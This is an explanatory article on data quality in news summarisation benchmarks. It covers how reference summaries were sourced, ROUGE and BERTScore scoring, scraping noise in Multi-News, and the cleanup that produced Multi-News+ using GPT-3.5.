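# Data quality in news summarisation benchmarks: reference summaries, source noise and the validity of scores

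## How news summarisation benchmarks are made and scored

In automatic summarisation, a computer program writes a short text that carries the main content of a longer one. Researchers compare programs by running them on the same benchmark. A benchmark consists of a fixed collection of articles, each stored with a summary that counts as the right answer, and an agreed method for scoring a program's summaries against the stored ones.

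Each item in a news summarisation benchmark pairs a source article (in some collections, several articles about one event) with a reference summary, which is the stored answer. The benchmark's creators divide these pairs into three sets. Developers train systems on the training set, which contains most of the pairs, adjust settings on the validation set, and report results on the test set. The system should not have had access to the test set's reference summaries beforehand. It writes a summary for every test article, a program scores each one against its reference summary, and the system's score is the average over the test set.

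The older collections came from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of evaluations for which people wrote several summaries of each article. These collections were carefully made but small. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond*, count 624 pairs in the 2003 collection and 500 in the 2004 collection, too few to train a large neural network. Commissioning several hundred thousand summaries was impractical, so researchers turned to short texts that newsrooms had already written for other purposes. A reference summary taken from such a text is an editorial reference.

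### Four datasets

*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) introduced CNN/DailyMail to test whether a program could answer questions about a document. Hermann and colleagues collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, two sites that add a few bullet points to each story. They made over a million questions by replacing one name in a bullet with a blank, as in "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson", where the article supplies the producer's name. They discarded questions whose answer did not occur in the article. Each bullet only had to contain a name that a reader could recover from the article, and the bullets did not have to add up to a summary.

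A year later, Nallapati and colleagues changed the collection script to restore all of a story's bullets to their original order, and treated them as one summary of several sentences. Their version replaced names with code numbers. In *Get To The Point*, See, Liu and Manning (2017) went back to the plain text, with 287,226 pairs for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,490 for testing. Later papers give almost the same figures, though the training count varies by about a hundred.

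The bullets are written for visitors to the website. See and colleagues observe that they sometimes form a self-contained summary and at other times "simply showcase a few interesting details". In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) write that highlights and introductions often contain things the article never mentions, or exaggerate to attract clicks, and that a system trained on them learns to promote a story.

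Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum because they wanted a dataset on which copying from the article would fail. They collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017 from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages. A BBC article opens with an introductory sentence, typically written by the article's author and labelled in the page's HTML. They removed this sentence from each article to use as the reference summary and kept the rest as the source article. About 36% of the words in XSum's reference summaries do not occur in the source article, compared with 17% for both the CNN and Daily Mail datasets. For two-word sequences, the share is 83%, compared with 54%.

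Cutting the first sentence of an article can make the rest hard to follow, because a reporter writes the second sentence for someone who has just read the first. In the example that Narayan and colleagues print, the first sentence reports that a light aircraft killed a man and a child while making an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. Without it, the source article starts "Authorities said the incident took place", and a reader has to work out from later sentences what the incident was. Those later sentences repeat the facts, but in some other articles the facts appear only in the first sentence. This is one way that unsupported content (a statement that the source article does not contain or imply) gets into XSum's reference summaries.

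The summaries in Newsroom (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) are short descriptions that publishers put in the header of a web page for search engines and social networks to show beside a link. Visitors to the page normally never see them. Grusky and colleagues crawled more than 100 million archived pages and ended with 1,321,995 article-summary pairs from 38 publishers, published between 1998 and 2017. They extracted the body of each article with a program called Readability, then dropped paragraphs of fewer than five words to remove adverts and picture captions. They also removed pairs in which the description overlapped too exactly with the article, since publishing software had probably copied it. They describe the texts as written "with the explicit purpose of summarization". That is a better claim than anyone could make for the CNN bullets, but the descriptions also have to persuade people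 to click, and the 38 publishers differ a good deal in how much they copy and how much they compress.

Multi-News is a benchmark for writing one summary of several articles. Editors at newser.com publish digests that retell a story and link to the reports they used. Fabbri, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-News*, used each digest as the reference summary and archived copies of the linked pages as the source articles, keeping the 56,216 cases with between two and ten sources. Of the 44,972 training examples, 23,894 have two source articles and 12,707 have three. The digests are long, averaging about 264 words, and 20 editors wrote 85% of them. A digest is much closer to an ordinary summary than a bullet or a link description is. The source articles are the weak point, because Fabbri and colleagues had to collect them from a very large number of sites (more than 1,500 appear at least five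 times) and the crawler sometimes saved something other than the story.

| Dataset | Reference summary | Original use of that text | Training / validation / test | Mean words, input and summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (See and colleagues' version) | Bullet points, joined | Highlights for visitors to the site | 287,226 / 13,368 / 11,490 | 781 and 56 |
| XSum | Opening sentence, cut from the article | Introduction to the story | 204,045 / 11,332 / 11,334 | 431 and 23 |
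| Newsroom | Description in the page's metadata | Text beside a link in search results and social media | 995,041 / 8% / 8%, and 8% unreleased | 659 and 27 |
| Multi-News | Digest from newser.com | An article in its own right | 44,972 / 5,622 / 5,622 | 2,103 and 264 |

### ROUGE and BERTScore

The usual score is ROUGE (Lin, 2004), a family of measures that count the words or word sequences a system's summary shares with the reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L measures the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

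Each of them comes in three forms, which *Automatic Generation of Highlights for Academic Paper Via Prompt-based Learning* (2026) writes out in the way most papers now use them:

- precision = matching units ÷ units in the system's summary
- recall = matching units ÷ units in the reference summary
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ROUGE-1 counts words, and ROUGE-2 counts word pairs. ROUGE-L divides the length of the common subsequence by the length of the text, both measured in words. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

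Early researchers preferred to score summaries by recall with a cap on length; the DUC measure, for instance, counted only the first 75 bytes. Nallapati and colleagues explain that the field moved to F1 because the cap differed between collections, which made results hard to compare, and recall without a cap favours longer summaries. F1 penalises padding, which lowers precision.

Lin's slides use "police killed the gunman" as an example reference summary. If a system writes "police said they killed the gunman on friday", its eight words include all four reference words, so ROUGE-1 recall is 4/4, precision is 4/8 and F1 is 0.67. ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words. The system's summary has seven pairs, including two of the reference summary's three ("killed the" and "the gunman"), so recall is 2/3, precision is 2/7 and F1 is 0.40. The table adds Lin's two variants and a paraphrase.

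| System's summary | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| police said they killed the gunman on friday | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| officers shot dead the attacker | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The third line reverses who killed whom but gets the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores as the second. Only its ROUGE-L score, which depends on word order, is lower. The last line reports the same event as the reference summary but scores lowest on every measure. Scores also depend on the settings. Many implementations first strip word endings so that "kill" and "killed" match, which would give the second line a perfect score of 1.

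The reference summary for one CNN story on people smuggling is "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". See and colleagues point out that "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would also be a valid summary, but its ROUGE score against this reference is zero.

BERTScore is designed to give credit for similar words as well as identical ones. A neural language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context. The program then pairs each word of one text with the most similar word of the other and averages the similarities, so "gunman" and "attacker" can count as a near match. BERTScore is still a reference-based metric, because it measures closeness to the stored summary.

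By about 2010, according to the history in *NLG Evaluation* (2026), the field expected summarisation papers to report ROUGE, and that has hardly changed. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed summarisation papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found ROUGE in 79% of them and BERTScore in 44%. Both figures are slightly low because some of the papers ran no systems. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) covered 3,334 text-generation papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the same two metrics dominated automatic evaluation of summaries. The use of language models as judges grew over those years, to 46% of all text-generation papers in 2025, but mostly researchers kept the old metrics as well. Yang and colleagues call this "metric inertia" and attribute it partly to datasets with one stored reference, because counting overlap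 with it is quick and always gives the same answer. They also checked 50 papers by hand to see whether the researchers had stated which quality each metric was supposed to measure. The researchers had done so for ROUGE in 11% of cases, and the qualities they named varied between papers.

### Lead-3, coverage and density

A ROUGE score of 40 means little without a baseline for comparison. The standard baseline is Lead-3, which returns the first three sentences of the article. On CNN/DailyMail, Lead-3 scored 40.34 on ROUGE-1, 17.70 on ROUGE-2 and 36.57 on ROUGE-L. A neural network that See and colleagues trained for more than three days scored slightly lower on all three, at 39.53, 17.28 and 36.38.

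They offer two explanations. The first is that news stories put the important things first. Their own network did better when it was given only the first 400 words or so of an article than when it was given 800. The second is that the choice of highlights is subjective. Articles in this dataset have 39 sentences on average, and there are many equally good ways to pick three or four points from one. A system that cannot predict which points an editor picked does best by copying from the top.

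Lead-3 can also be used to check how comparable scores from different papers are. Grusky and colleagues ran it on CNN/DailyMail and got a ROUGE-1 score of 38.64, which is 1.7 points lower than See and colleagues' score for it. The two groups presumably prepared the text differently. The difference is twice the gap between Lead-3 and See and colleagues' best model.

How well copying from the article works depends on how the reference summaries were produced. Grusky and colleagues devised two measures of how much a summary copies, called coverage and density. Their program reads the summary from left to right and at each point marks the longest sequence of words that also appears in the article, which they call a fragment. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in a fragment. Density is the average length of the fragment to which a word belongs, calculated by dividing the sum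 of the squared fragment lengths by the number of words in the summary. For example, a ten-word summary with one fragment of three words and another of four has a coverage of (3 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16) ÷ 10 = 2.5. If all seven copied words were in one fragment, coverage would still be 0.7 but density would be 4.9.

A summary with high coverage and low density uses the article's words in a new order. A summary with high values of both copies from the article and is called extractive, while one that mainly rewords the article is called abstractive. Neither number measures accuracy, because a summary can rearrange the article's words into a claim that the article does not make.

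CNN/DailyMail has higher coverage and density than DUC, the New York Times corpus or any of the Newsroom publishers that Grusky and colleagues plotted, and Fabbri and colleagues found Multi-News similar to it. The lead baseline's score depends heavily on how extractively the reference summaries were written. When Grusky and colleagues split Newsroom into three groups by how extractive the reference summaries were, Lead-3 scored 53.05 on ROUGE-1 in the most extractive group, 25.15 in the middle one and 13.69 in the most abstractive. On XSum, where the baseline uses only one sentence to match the one-sentence reference summaries, Narayan and colleagues measured 16.30 on ROUGE-1 and 1.61 on ROUGE-2.

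### Kendall's tau

Since the absolute numbers shift like this, researchers rely mostly on how a benchmark ranks systems. To test a metric, they ask people to rate the output of several systems, then compare the ranking based on those ratings with the metric's ranking. The agreement between the two rankings is called the system-level correlation and is often measured with Kendall's tau.

Tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose people rank four systems A, B, C, D from best to worst, and ROUGE ranks them A, B, D, C. The rankings agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree on one, C and D. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and 0 means that the rankings agree on half the pairs, as expected by chance. A tau of 0.5 means that they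 disagree on one pair in four.

The number of systems matters when reading these figures. A single swap lowers tau by a third of a point when there are four systems, but by less than 0.02 when there are 16, because 16 systems form 120 pairs. Tau can also compare two rankings from the same metric. Casola and colleagues use it this way to test whether the ranking holds when the same systems are scored against different sets of reference summaries.

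### What a score takes for granted

People who conclude that system A summarises better than system B because it scores higher are making two assumptions. They assume that the reference summary is a good summary of the text the system received, and that this text is the news story. The benchmark's validity, the degree to which its scores support the claim people make from them, depends on both assumptions.

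Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of evaluation practice, criticise researchers' reliance on reference summaries. Almost all common metrics score output higher the closer it is to the reference, but the three authors consider this similarity misleading. A few references cannot cover all the good ways to write a text, and word overlap can reward output that resembles the reference but has a different meaning. Faulty references make the problem worse because they can reward unsupported content. If a reference summary includes a first name that the article omits, a system that guesses the name correctly scores higher than one that uses only information in the article.

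Grusky and colleagues found that summaries much closer to the references can still get lower ratings from people. They wrote a program that reads the reference summary, which a real summarisation system cannot see, and returns every fragment of it that occurs in the article, in the right order. On Newsroom, the program scored 88.46 on ROUGE-1, against 30.49 for Lead-3. Crowdworkers then rated a sample of 60 summaries from each system, and the program averaged 3.08 while Lead-3 averaged 4.08. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because a summary reads badly when its unmatched words are missing. But the raters also found the program's summaries less informative (2.91 against 3.98), even though they contained nearly everything that the reference summaries and the articles had in common.

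The assumption that the input contains the news to be summarised gets less attention, perhaps because it seems too obvious to state. XSum partly violates it by design, since its source articles lack their first sentence. Multi-News can violate it entirely when one of the inputs is an error page or an unrelated article. A system cannot summarise a report it never received, so its score drops for a reason unrelated to its ability. Bad input may also change the ranking of systems, even though they all receive it, because a system that copies from the top of its input will copy an error message that another has learned to skip.

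## Finding noise in the source articles

A scraper, the program that extracts an article from a web page, relies on assumptions about where the story is. If a page doesn't fit them, the scraper saves other text, which becomes source noise. Multi-News is especially prone to this because its articles come from many sites. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Text Summarization* that checking such large collections by hand is not feasible. Dataset creators usually only strip out the markup and discard obviously broken examples with a few simple rules.

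### Where the noise comes from

One Multi-News digest reports that researchers have found a possible weapon against malaria in the blood of toddlers. Only one of its three source documents is about malaria. Another begins "Starting in 1996, Alexa Internet has been donating their crawl data", and the third explains what a focused crawl is. In *Multi-News+*, Choi, Yun and colleagues (2024) trace such texts to the Wayback Machine, from which Fabbri and colleagues downloaded their pages. The archive provides descriptions of the crawls that produced its copies, and the scraper apparently collected these descriptions instead of the articles.

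Other noise comes from the platforms and publishers that the digests link to. For a digest about a tweet by the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, one source document is a reply calling him a misogynist, and another is Twitter's instructions for adding a location to a tweet. Some documents contain a Dow Jones notice that the copy is "for your personal, non-commercial use only", with directions for ordering reprints. In other cases, the site probably sent the crawler a cookie or paywall message instead of the story. One such page contains a request to enable cookies, and another contains a notice that the month's five free articles have run out.

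A scraper can also save the wrong part of a page that loaded correctly. One digest about Politwoops, a website that keeps tweets deleted by politicians, has five of the site's pages as its sources. Each page showed different content beside the same description of the site, but the scraper saved only the description each time. The digest mentions John McCain mocking Vladimir Putin's tears, a detail no system could get from the five saved documents. Mistakes like this also produce duplicates. Empty documents presumably come from pages where the scraper found nothing it recognised as an article.

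Usable articles can also contain noise. One document about a television series opens with the Alexa notice before the real text. An Associated Press story about Mike Tyson includes the caption of an old photograph, with its date. A notice about a crawl for the US National Archives contains the string "& to examp;", apparently a badly decoded ampersand. For *TeSum*, Urlana, Surange and colleagues (2022) scraped Telugu news sites and had to strip out HTML tags and stock phrases such as article dates and city names.

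Choi and colleagues read the 153 documents in 60 randomly chosen Multi-News sets and found 24 irrelevant ones. Seventeen were system messages like those described above, and the other seven were unrelated to the summary.

### An audit with search patterns

Kryściński and colleagues checked CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom by hand and noticed that many faults recurred in the same form. They wrote regular expressions (patterns that a program can search for) and other simple rules to estimate how common these faults were. One CNN/DailyMail reference summary about the footballer Michael Carrick ends with "READ:" and the headline of another article. One from Newsroom includes an invitation to visit the Washington Post's website. Other flawed examples contained placeholder text or unparsed HTML.

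| Share of examples affected | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.47% | 5.92% | 4.19% |
| Newsroom | 3.21% | 3.22% | 3.17% |

These percentages mainly reflect faults in the reference summaries, so they are not estimates of how many source articles are faulty. They are also probably too low, because a pattern finds only the kinds of fault that somebody has already noticed. In CNN/DailyMail, the test set's rate is nine times that of the training set and amounts to about 480 pairs. Anyone who checked only the training set, which is by far the largest split, would have concluded that the problem was negligible.

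### Cheap checks and their results on Multi-News

Urlana and colleagues developed automatic checks for 92,941 article-summary pairs they had collected from crowdworkers. Choi and colleagues ran the same checks on the 56,216 sets in Multi-News.

| Check | Number flagged |
|---|---|
| Source document is empty | 570 |
| Source document repeats another in the same set | 544 |
| Source has fewer than 4 sentences | 45 |
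| Source has fewer than 40 words | 7 |
| Compression below 50% | 31,994 |
| Compression above 80% | 390 |

The checks for empty and duplicate documents are the safest, because deleting what they flag loses no information. Together they flagged 1,114 documents, or 0.7% of the total.

The counts for very short sources look too low. The Alexa notice has 31 words in two sentences, so it should fail both length checks, and there are many notices like it. Short notices pass when they share a set with a long article, because Choi and colleagues joined the documents in each set before measuring length. Measuring each document separately would catch the Alexa notice, but it would also flag some short documents that belong in their sets, such as the reply to Tucker Carlson, so someone would have to read the flagged documents.

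Another easy check, which is not on the list, is to count how many sets contain the same sentence. The Alexa notice appears in the sources for two unrelated stories, the malaria digest and a digest about Mike Tyson entering a bird in a songbird contest. A news agency sentence can legitimately appear in several sets about one event, but boilerplate repeats so often that reading the most frequent strings should be enough to tell the two apart.

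None of these rules depends on what a document is about. The cookie message that Choi and colleagues print is grammatical and has more than 100 words in five sentences, so it passes both length checks even on its own. An article about the wrong event looks like any other article, so a program has to compare it with the digest or with the other documents in the set to recognise it. Choi and colleagues had a language model compare each document with the digest, and it classified about 18% of the documents as irrelevant.

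The compression check flagged more than half of the dataset, but for reasons unrelated to noise. Compression here means the percentage by which a summary is shorter than its article, so a 50-word summary of a 120-word article has a compression of 58%. Urlana and colleagues, whose articles averaged about 120 words, accepted values between 50% and 80%. They wanted summaries to be much shorter than the articles, but feared that compression above 80% would lose important information.

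Choi and colleagues report an average of 229 words for a Multi-News digest and 434 for its source text, so a typical digest is more than half as long as its source. They attribute the low compression to the greater amount of information in multiple source documents, but more source text would raise the compression percentage. The source length is odd because Fabbri and colleagues measured an average of 2,103 words for the joined documents. Choi and colleagues may have used a version cut to 500 tokens (words and punctuation marks), the limit that Fabbri and colleagues set for their own neural models. If they also left out punctuation, that could explain why 434 is 87% of 500 and why their average digest length is 87% of Fabbri and colleagues' figure. On the full text, average compression would be about 87%, and many sets would exceed the upper limit instead.

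Filtering with Urlana and colleagues' rules made the training data worse. BART, a neural summariser, scored 48.64 on ROUGE-1 after training on the original Multi-News and 47.48 after training on the filtered version. For T5, another neural model, the score fell from 40.11 to 39.30. This is probably because the compression rule removed so many good examples.

### How noise reaches a score

A summarisation system can copy noise from the source articles into its summary. For example, one of Fabbri and colleagues' baselines joins the first sentence of every source document. On the malaria set, two of the three sentences in its summary would be about web crawling, which would lower its ROUGE precision.

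Noise also takes up space when a system can read only a limited amount of text. Fabbri and colleagues divided the 500 tokens equally among the documents and gave any tokens a short document didn't use to the others. With three documents, each gets about 167 tokens, so a long irrelevant article uses a third of the input, while a 31-word notice takes very little space from the other two. Other systems divide the limit equally without reassigning unused tokens. If one of three documents in a 1,024-token input is such a notice, it wastes about 300 tokens that could have gone to the story.

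Noise is most damaging when it replaces the text the editor summarised, as on the Politwoops pages, and leaves the system nothing to summarise.

### Adding noise within articles

To measure how noise affects summaries, researchers add it to clean inputs and compare the scores. Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, inserted lines of Python code, emoji, web addresses or random sentences from the web between the sentences of an article. They used XSum, CNN/DailyMail and two collections of conversations and social media posts. For each dataset, they trained the neural summariser PEGASUS in three sizes, from 50 million to 500 million parameters. They left out long articles so that the added text could not push any of the original past the input length limit, so the limit did not cause the losses. The table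 gives ROUGE-1 scores for inputs in which half of the tokens were noise.

| Input | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, clean | 43.35 | 47.03 | 48.92 |
| XSum with code | 31.54 | 38.74 | 47.53 |
| XSum with random sentences | 32.38 | 36.54 | 42.67 |
| CNN/DailyMail, clean | 44.50 | 45.70 | 46.20 |
| CNN/DailyMail with code | 36.74 | 38.54 | 42.23 |
| CNN/DailyMail with random sentences | 42.63 | 44.09 | 44.81 |

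Of the four kinds of noise, the random sentences are the closest to real boilerplate. They lower scores by 6 to 11 points on XSum but by less than 2 on CNN/DailyMail. Noise also changes the gap between systems. The large model leads the base model by 1.9 points on clean XSum articles and by 8.8 when the input contains code, but most of that larger gap reflects tolerance of code, not skill at summarising news. Larger models are not always more robust, though. On the conversations, random sentences lower the large model's score by 11.3 points and the small model's by 10.8.

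Some of the failures come from faulty reference summaries. When Krishna and colleagues added code to XSum's validation articles, the base model produced "All images are copyrighted." as its summary 62 times, compared with 7 times on the clean articles. That sentence is the reference summary for 39 training articles. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a model given noisy input can fall back on sentences that were frequent in its training data.

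Krishna and colleagues also tried to find out where in the model noise does its damage. PEGASUS has an encoder, which turns the input into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the summary from them. They let the encoder process the noisy article, then deleted the numbers for the noise before the decoder started. This recovered part of the lost performance on XSum. It recovered none on CNN/DailyMail, which means the noise had already distorted the encoding of the real sentences.

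Their method for removing noise uses the same encoder. It averages the numbers for the words in each sentence into a vector z and computes

score(z) = (z − μ₁)ᵀ Σ₁⁻¹ (z − μ₁) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

where μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance of sentence vectors from the dataset's own articles, and μ₀ and Σ₀ are those of sentences from the general web. A high score means that the sentence resembles the web more than it resembles the dataset. The program deletes every sentence that scores above the 99th percentile for clean articles, so it needs no examples of noise.

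For the base model on XSum with random sentences as noise, filtering raised ROUGE-1 from 36.54 to 43.88, recovering most of the drop from 47.03. For the same model on CNN/DailyMail with code as noise, filtering lowered the score from 38.54 to 36.66. Krishna and colleagues found that filtering usually did harm when less than about 70% of what it removed was noise, even if it caught nearly all the noise. Anyone cleaning a benchmark should therefore worry more about deleting real sentences than about missing some boilerplate.

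These results probably overstate the effect of ordinary scraping errors, because half of the input was noise and the models' training data contained little like it. Krishna and colleagues suspect that emoji and web addresses did less harm because the training articles already contained some. Multi-News likewise contains thousands of archive notices, so systems trained on it may have learned to ignore them.

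### Adding whole documents

In *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization*, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of whole documents that do not belong, the kind of noise that matters most for Multi-News. In one experiment they pooled all the dataset's source articles, used each digest as a search query and gave the summariser the top results instead of the original articles. About a third of the documents did not belong to the set when they used three results per digest, and nearly four in five did not when they used ten. The search also missed some of the original articles (26% with three results and 18% with ten), so the losses in score reflect both added and missing text. The scores below are averages of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, calculated from the losses they report.

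| System | Original articles | Three search results | Ten search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMERA | 31.66 | 28.84 | 24.27 |
| PEGASUS | 31.23 | 29.15 | 22.74 |
| LSG-BART | 30.05 | 28.28 | 23.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.86 | 22.27 | 21.40 |

The top three systems, all trained on Multi-News, rank differently in each column. PEGASUS leads LSG-BART by 1.2 points on the original articles and trails it by 0.9 with ten search results, possibly in part because its input is limited to 1,024 tokens, or about 100 from each of ten documents, while LSG-BART's limit is 4,096. GPT-3.5, which was given only two example summaries in its prompt, has the smallest drop in score and comes much closer to the others. For comparison, Giorgi and colleagues cite an average difference of about 0.5 ROUGE points between systems compared in conference papers.

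Three annotators also compared PRIMERA's summaries of the original articles with its summaries of three search results, on 50 test examples. Leaving out ties, they judged the summaries of the original articles more informative by 69 votes to 27. In one case, the original articles described a fundraising campaign for the actress Dawn Wells. The search added a story about a different campaign, for a musician whose wife had died in childbirth, and PRIMERA summarised that story instead.

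In further tests, Giorgi and colleagues changed the original sets in one way at a time. Duplicates had almost no effect, even when they repeated more than 80% of the documents, so the 544 duplicates in Multi-News probably do little harm to scores. Adding irrelevant documents lowered scores, even in small numbers. Removing documents at random also lowered scores, but removing those least similar to the digest first had little effect until more than 60% were gone. Many digests evidently draw on only some of their sources, so adding an irrelevant document can lower scores more than removing a marginal one.

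### Newer models and irrelevant text

Current models can read far more than a Multi-News set, so noise no longer pushes the story out of the input, but it can still distract them. The most detailed recent measurements come from question answering. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) hid one passage containing the answer in an input of up to 128,000 tokens. They filled the rest with a mixture of harmless filler and passages that were on the topic of the question but did not answer it. Replacing all the filler with these related passages lowered accuracy, and the first 10% of them caused much of the drop (58% for one model, Qwen2.5-7B).

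Gao and colleagues explain this through attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. If p is the share of related passages in the added text, the answer passage receives roughly

1 ÷ (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

of the attention, where a is the total pull that the added text would have if it were all filler, b is the pull if it were all related passages, and c covers the instructions and the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, b was about 340 times a. At p = 0.1, the related passages therefore account for 97% of the competing pull, and adding more of them changes little. This also limits what filtering can achieve. Gao and colleagues shortened the input from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, and accuracy rose by about the same amount whether they removed related or random passages. Removing related passages had a clear advantage only when almost none were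 left.

By this account, an archive notice in a Multi-News set should do much less harm than a story about the wrong fundraising campaign. The effect sizes will not carry over, since Multi-News sets are far shorter and Gao and colleagues did not test summarisation. But other work also finds that the harm depends on what the extra text is about. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, reports that a single irrelevant passage can lower accuracy by up to 30%, with larger losses for passages closer in meaning to the relevant text. *MUDDLE* (2026) summarises research in which off-topic documents sometimes improved the answers.

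Source length can itself lower a model's performance. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), a test on legal tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate fell as the source documents grew longer, and adding a short summary of each document did not help.

Noise can also affect language models through the examples in their prompts. Choi and colleagues showed two small models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, two worked examples and then asked them to summarise Multi-News sets. When both examples contained noisy documents, BERTScore fell from 0.600 to 0.595 for Mistral and from 0.604 to 0.602 for Llama.

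## Removing irrelevant articles from Multi-News with a language model

Choi and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to find the irrelevant articles that checks on length and duplication miss. They released the result as Multi-News+, which keeps the summaries and the training, validation and test splits of Multi-News but drops the source articles that the model classified as irrelevant.

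They present this as the first use of language models to improve a real dataset, but *Can Large Language Models Fix Data Annotation* (Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) had already used ChatGPT to rewrite the queries in another summarisation dataset. Deleting source articles was new, however.

### The prompt and the vote

For each set, Choi and colleagues gave the model the digest and all the numbered source documents, and asked which were not relevant. Their instructions defined a relevant document as one that mentions the digest's key points, and gave Twitter alerts and location information as examples of irrelevant text. The model had to explain its reasoning, then list the numbers of the irrelevant documents or answer "None".

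The prompt also contains three worked examples, one of which uses the set about Tucker Carlson's tweet. Its sample answer discusses each of the four documents in turn. It keeps the reply that calls Carlson a misogynist, because the digest is about the backlash, and rejects Twitter's instructions for adding a location. Asking a model to write out its reasoning, known as chain-of-thought prompting, often improves its answers and lets a person see why it rejected a document.

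Choi and colleagues ran the prompt five times per set and deleted the documents that a majority of the runs had listed. They deleted only whole documents, so a good article with an archive notice at the top was either kept with the notice or deleted.

Each run used about 3,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens. At the quoted prices, that is $0.0019 per run, or about $530 for five runs on each of the 56,216 sets. The reported total is about $550.

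### How much the model removed

Choi and colleagues write that 27,052 of 153,091 articles (17.7%) were noise, but their table of the three splits shows 156,289 articles before cleaning and 127,269 after, a reduction of 29,020 (18.6%). They do not explain the difference, and the 1,114 empty and duplicate documents are too few to account for it. Giorgi and colleagues report a third total for the whole dataset, 154,544 documents, and *Attributable by Construction* (2026) reports 15,742 in the test set, 237 more than Choi and colleagues.

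| Split | Sets before | Sets after | Articles before | Articles after | Articles removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 44,972 | 44,668 | 125,417 | 102,057 | 18.6% |
| Validation | 5,622 | 5,585 | 15,367 | 12,509 | 18.6% |
| Test | 5,622 | 5,584 | 15,505 | 12,703 | 18.1% |

The model rejected every source document in 379 sets, including the one about Politwoops. Choi and colleagues left these sets out of training and testing but kept them in the released file. The remaining sets have 2.3 articles on average, down from 2.8. More than half of the original training sets had only two sources, so many sets probably have just one now, which makes them single-article summarisation tasks.

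### How often the deletions were wrong

Three volunteers checked the 379 empty sets by reading the digest, the articles and the model's reasoning. A set counted as an error if even one volunteer objected, and they confirmed 356 sets (93.9%). This standard is strict, but seeing the model's reasoning may have made the volunteers more inclined to agree with it. The empty sets are also unusual, because most deletions happen in sets where the model kept at least one article.

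The check on 60 random validation sets is more informative about ordinary deletions. The model removed 26 of the 153 documents in these sets, 24 of them correctly, and missed no irrelevant documents. Choi and colleagues report a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.984, but those figures are for identifying relevant documents. The precision for deletions is 24/26, or 92%.

If the same error rate held for the whole dataset, about 2,100 of the 27,052 deleted articles would have belonged in their sets. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on two errors in a sample of 26. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 25%, or from 260 to 6,800 articles. Reading about 700 deleted documents would narrow this to roughly two percentage points either way. The model may also have missed some irrelevant documents. None of the 127 kept documents in the sample were irrelevant, but the true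 rate could still be as high as 2.3%, or nearly 3,000 documents across the dataset.

Even at the pessimistic end of the interval, three quarters of the deletions would be correct. Krishna and colleagues found that filtering usually did harm when less than about 70% of deletions were correct, but they were deleting sentences, and the threshold may differ for whole documents.

In the errors that Choi and colleagues describe from the sample, the wrongly deleted documents were minor sources. One supplied only the end of the digest, and the other gave background. The model made a worse error in the set about Mike Tyson's songbird contest. It rejected an Associated Press story because an unrelated photo caption above the text mentions a tennis exhibition. The editor had evidently worked from this story, since its opening words are almost identical to the digest's.

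Another error concerns a digest about Gwyneth Paltrow's relationship with her former husband, Chris Martin, based on an interview in *Glamour*. The model rejected both sources. One is a magazine profile that mentions the separation in passing and reads like the opening of the *Glamour* interview. The other reports what Paltrow said on the radio about former partners, mainly Brad Pitt. Choi and colleagues count only the profile as wrongly rejected. But the digest ends by inviting readers to click for her comments on "her other famous exes", which is probably why the editor linked to the radio story.

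In all of these cases the model rejected an article that was only partly about the digest's subject. Deleting such articles makes the benchmark cleaner but also easier, because they force the system to decide what to leave out, which is a large part of what makes summarising several documents difficult.

### Five votes from one model

Voting works well when the voters make different mistakes. If each run were right 90% of the time and the runs erred independently, a majority of five would be right 99% of the time. Five runs of one model with one prompt are not independent, however. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studies voting on competition mathematics, gives the effective number of votes as

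N_eff = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. At ρ = 0.3, five votes are worth 2.3. Nobody has measured ρ for GPT-3.5 on Multi-News. Choi and colleagues write that the vote corrected occasional mistakes by single runs, without saying how many.

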